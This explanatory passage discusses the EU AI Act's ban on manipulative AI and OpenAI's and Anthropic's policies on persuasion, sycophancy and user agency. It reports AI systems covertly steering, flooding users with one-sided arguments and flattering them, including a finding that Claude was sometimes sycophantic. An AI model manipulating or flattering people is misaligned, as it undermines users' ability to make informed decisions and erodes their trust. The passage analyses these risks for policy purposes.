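Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead people to make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm to them or others, or be reasonably likely to. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

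The ban probably wouldn't cover the covert coach, which might count as deceptive, but losing $100 on a laptop is unlikely to count as significant harm. The flooder would probably fall outside the ban too, since it is open about its view and everything it says is true. A flattering chatbot is a borderline case. The ban covers harmful effects that nobody intended, but lawyers could argue about whether a habit picked up in training is "purposefully" manipulative.

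A separate rule prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities that come from age, disability or a particular social or economic situation, again only where significant harm results or is likely. It doesn't cover the wish to be told you were right in a family matter, because almost everyone has that wish.

One argument for setting the bar this high is that a broader ban could catch ordinary advertising and psychological treatment, which the Act's preamble says it isn't meant to restrict when they are lawful. But the high bar limits the ban to disasters, such as a chatbot that persuades someone to hand over their savings, and leaves most everyday influence alone. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr see a better model for everyday persuasion in the EU's rules on political advertising, which don't cover chatbots but do require advertisers to name their sponsors and explain how they target people.

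### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

Developers' own policies go further than the law. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including human agency, as announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The model should approach questions objectively unless someone asks it to take a side, and it shouldn't infer such a request from a guess about what users want to hear.

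OpenAI also addresses endorsement, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that they might regret it and help them think it over. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". This keeps the model from acting on approval that it could itself have produced.

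The model still has to choose which possible regrets to mention, and that choice can steer you as much as an argument would. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance in hard cases. In March 2026, OpenAI wrote in *our approach to the model spec* that it didn't want to end up "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". OpenAI can't avoid this entirely, because deciding when a harm to your uncle is worth mentioning is a moral judgement.

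Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude draws on all three ideas about manipulation. Claude should change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence, good arguments and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant, and never by exploiting psychological weaknesses. Any influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing is a warning sign. Anthropic also wants Claude to encourage independent thinking and to offer balanced perspectives where relevant, which would rule out much of what the flooder does. Anthropic considers reliance on Claude acceptable if users would endorse it on reflection, so it too has to worry about where that endorsement comes from.

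Both documents describe what the companies are aiming for. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*), and Anthropic's study found that Claude was sometimes sycophantic. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can also change most of the defaults. A campaign could ask for a chatbot that argues for its side, and nothing suggests the models would refuse. In August 2025, Chen and colleagues told models from four companies to argue about immigration or the minimum wage, and the models did so in every conversation.

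Cheng and colleagues want regulators to require tests of sycophancy before companies release a model. For moral advice, regulators could use the kind of test that van Nuenen and Sachdeva mention, in which a model receives each side of a dispute separately.
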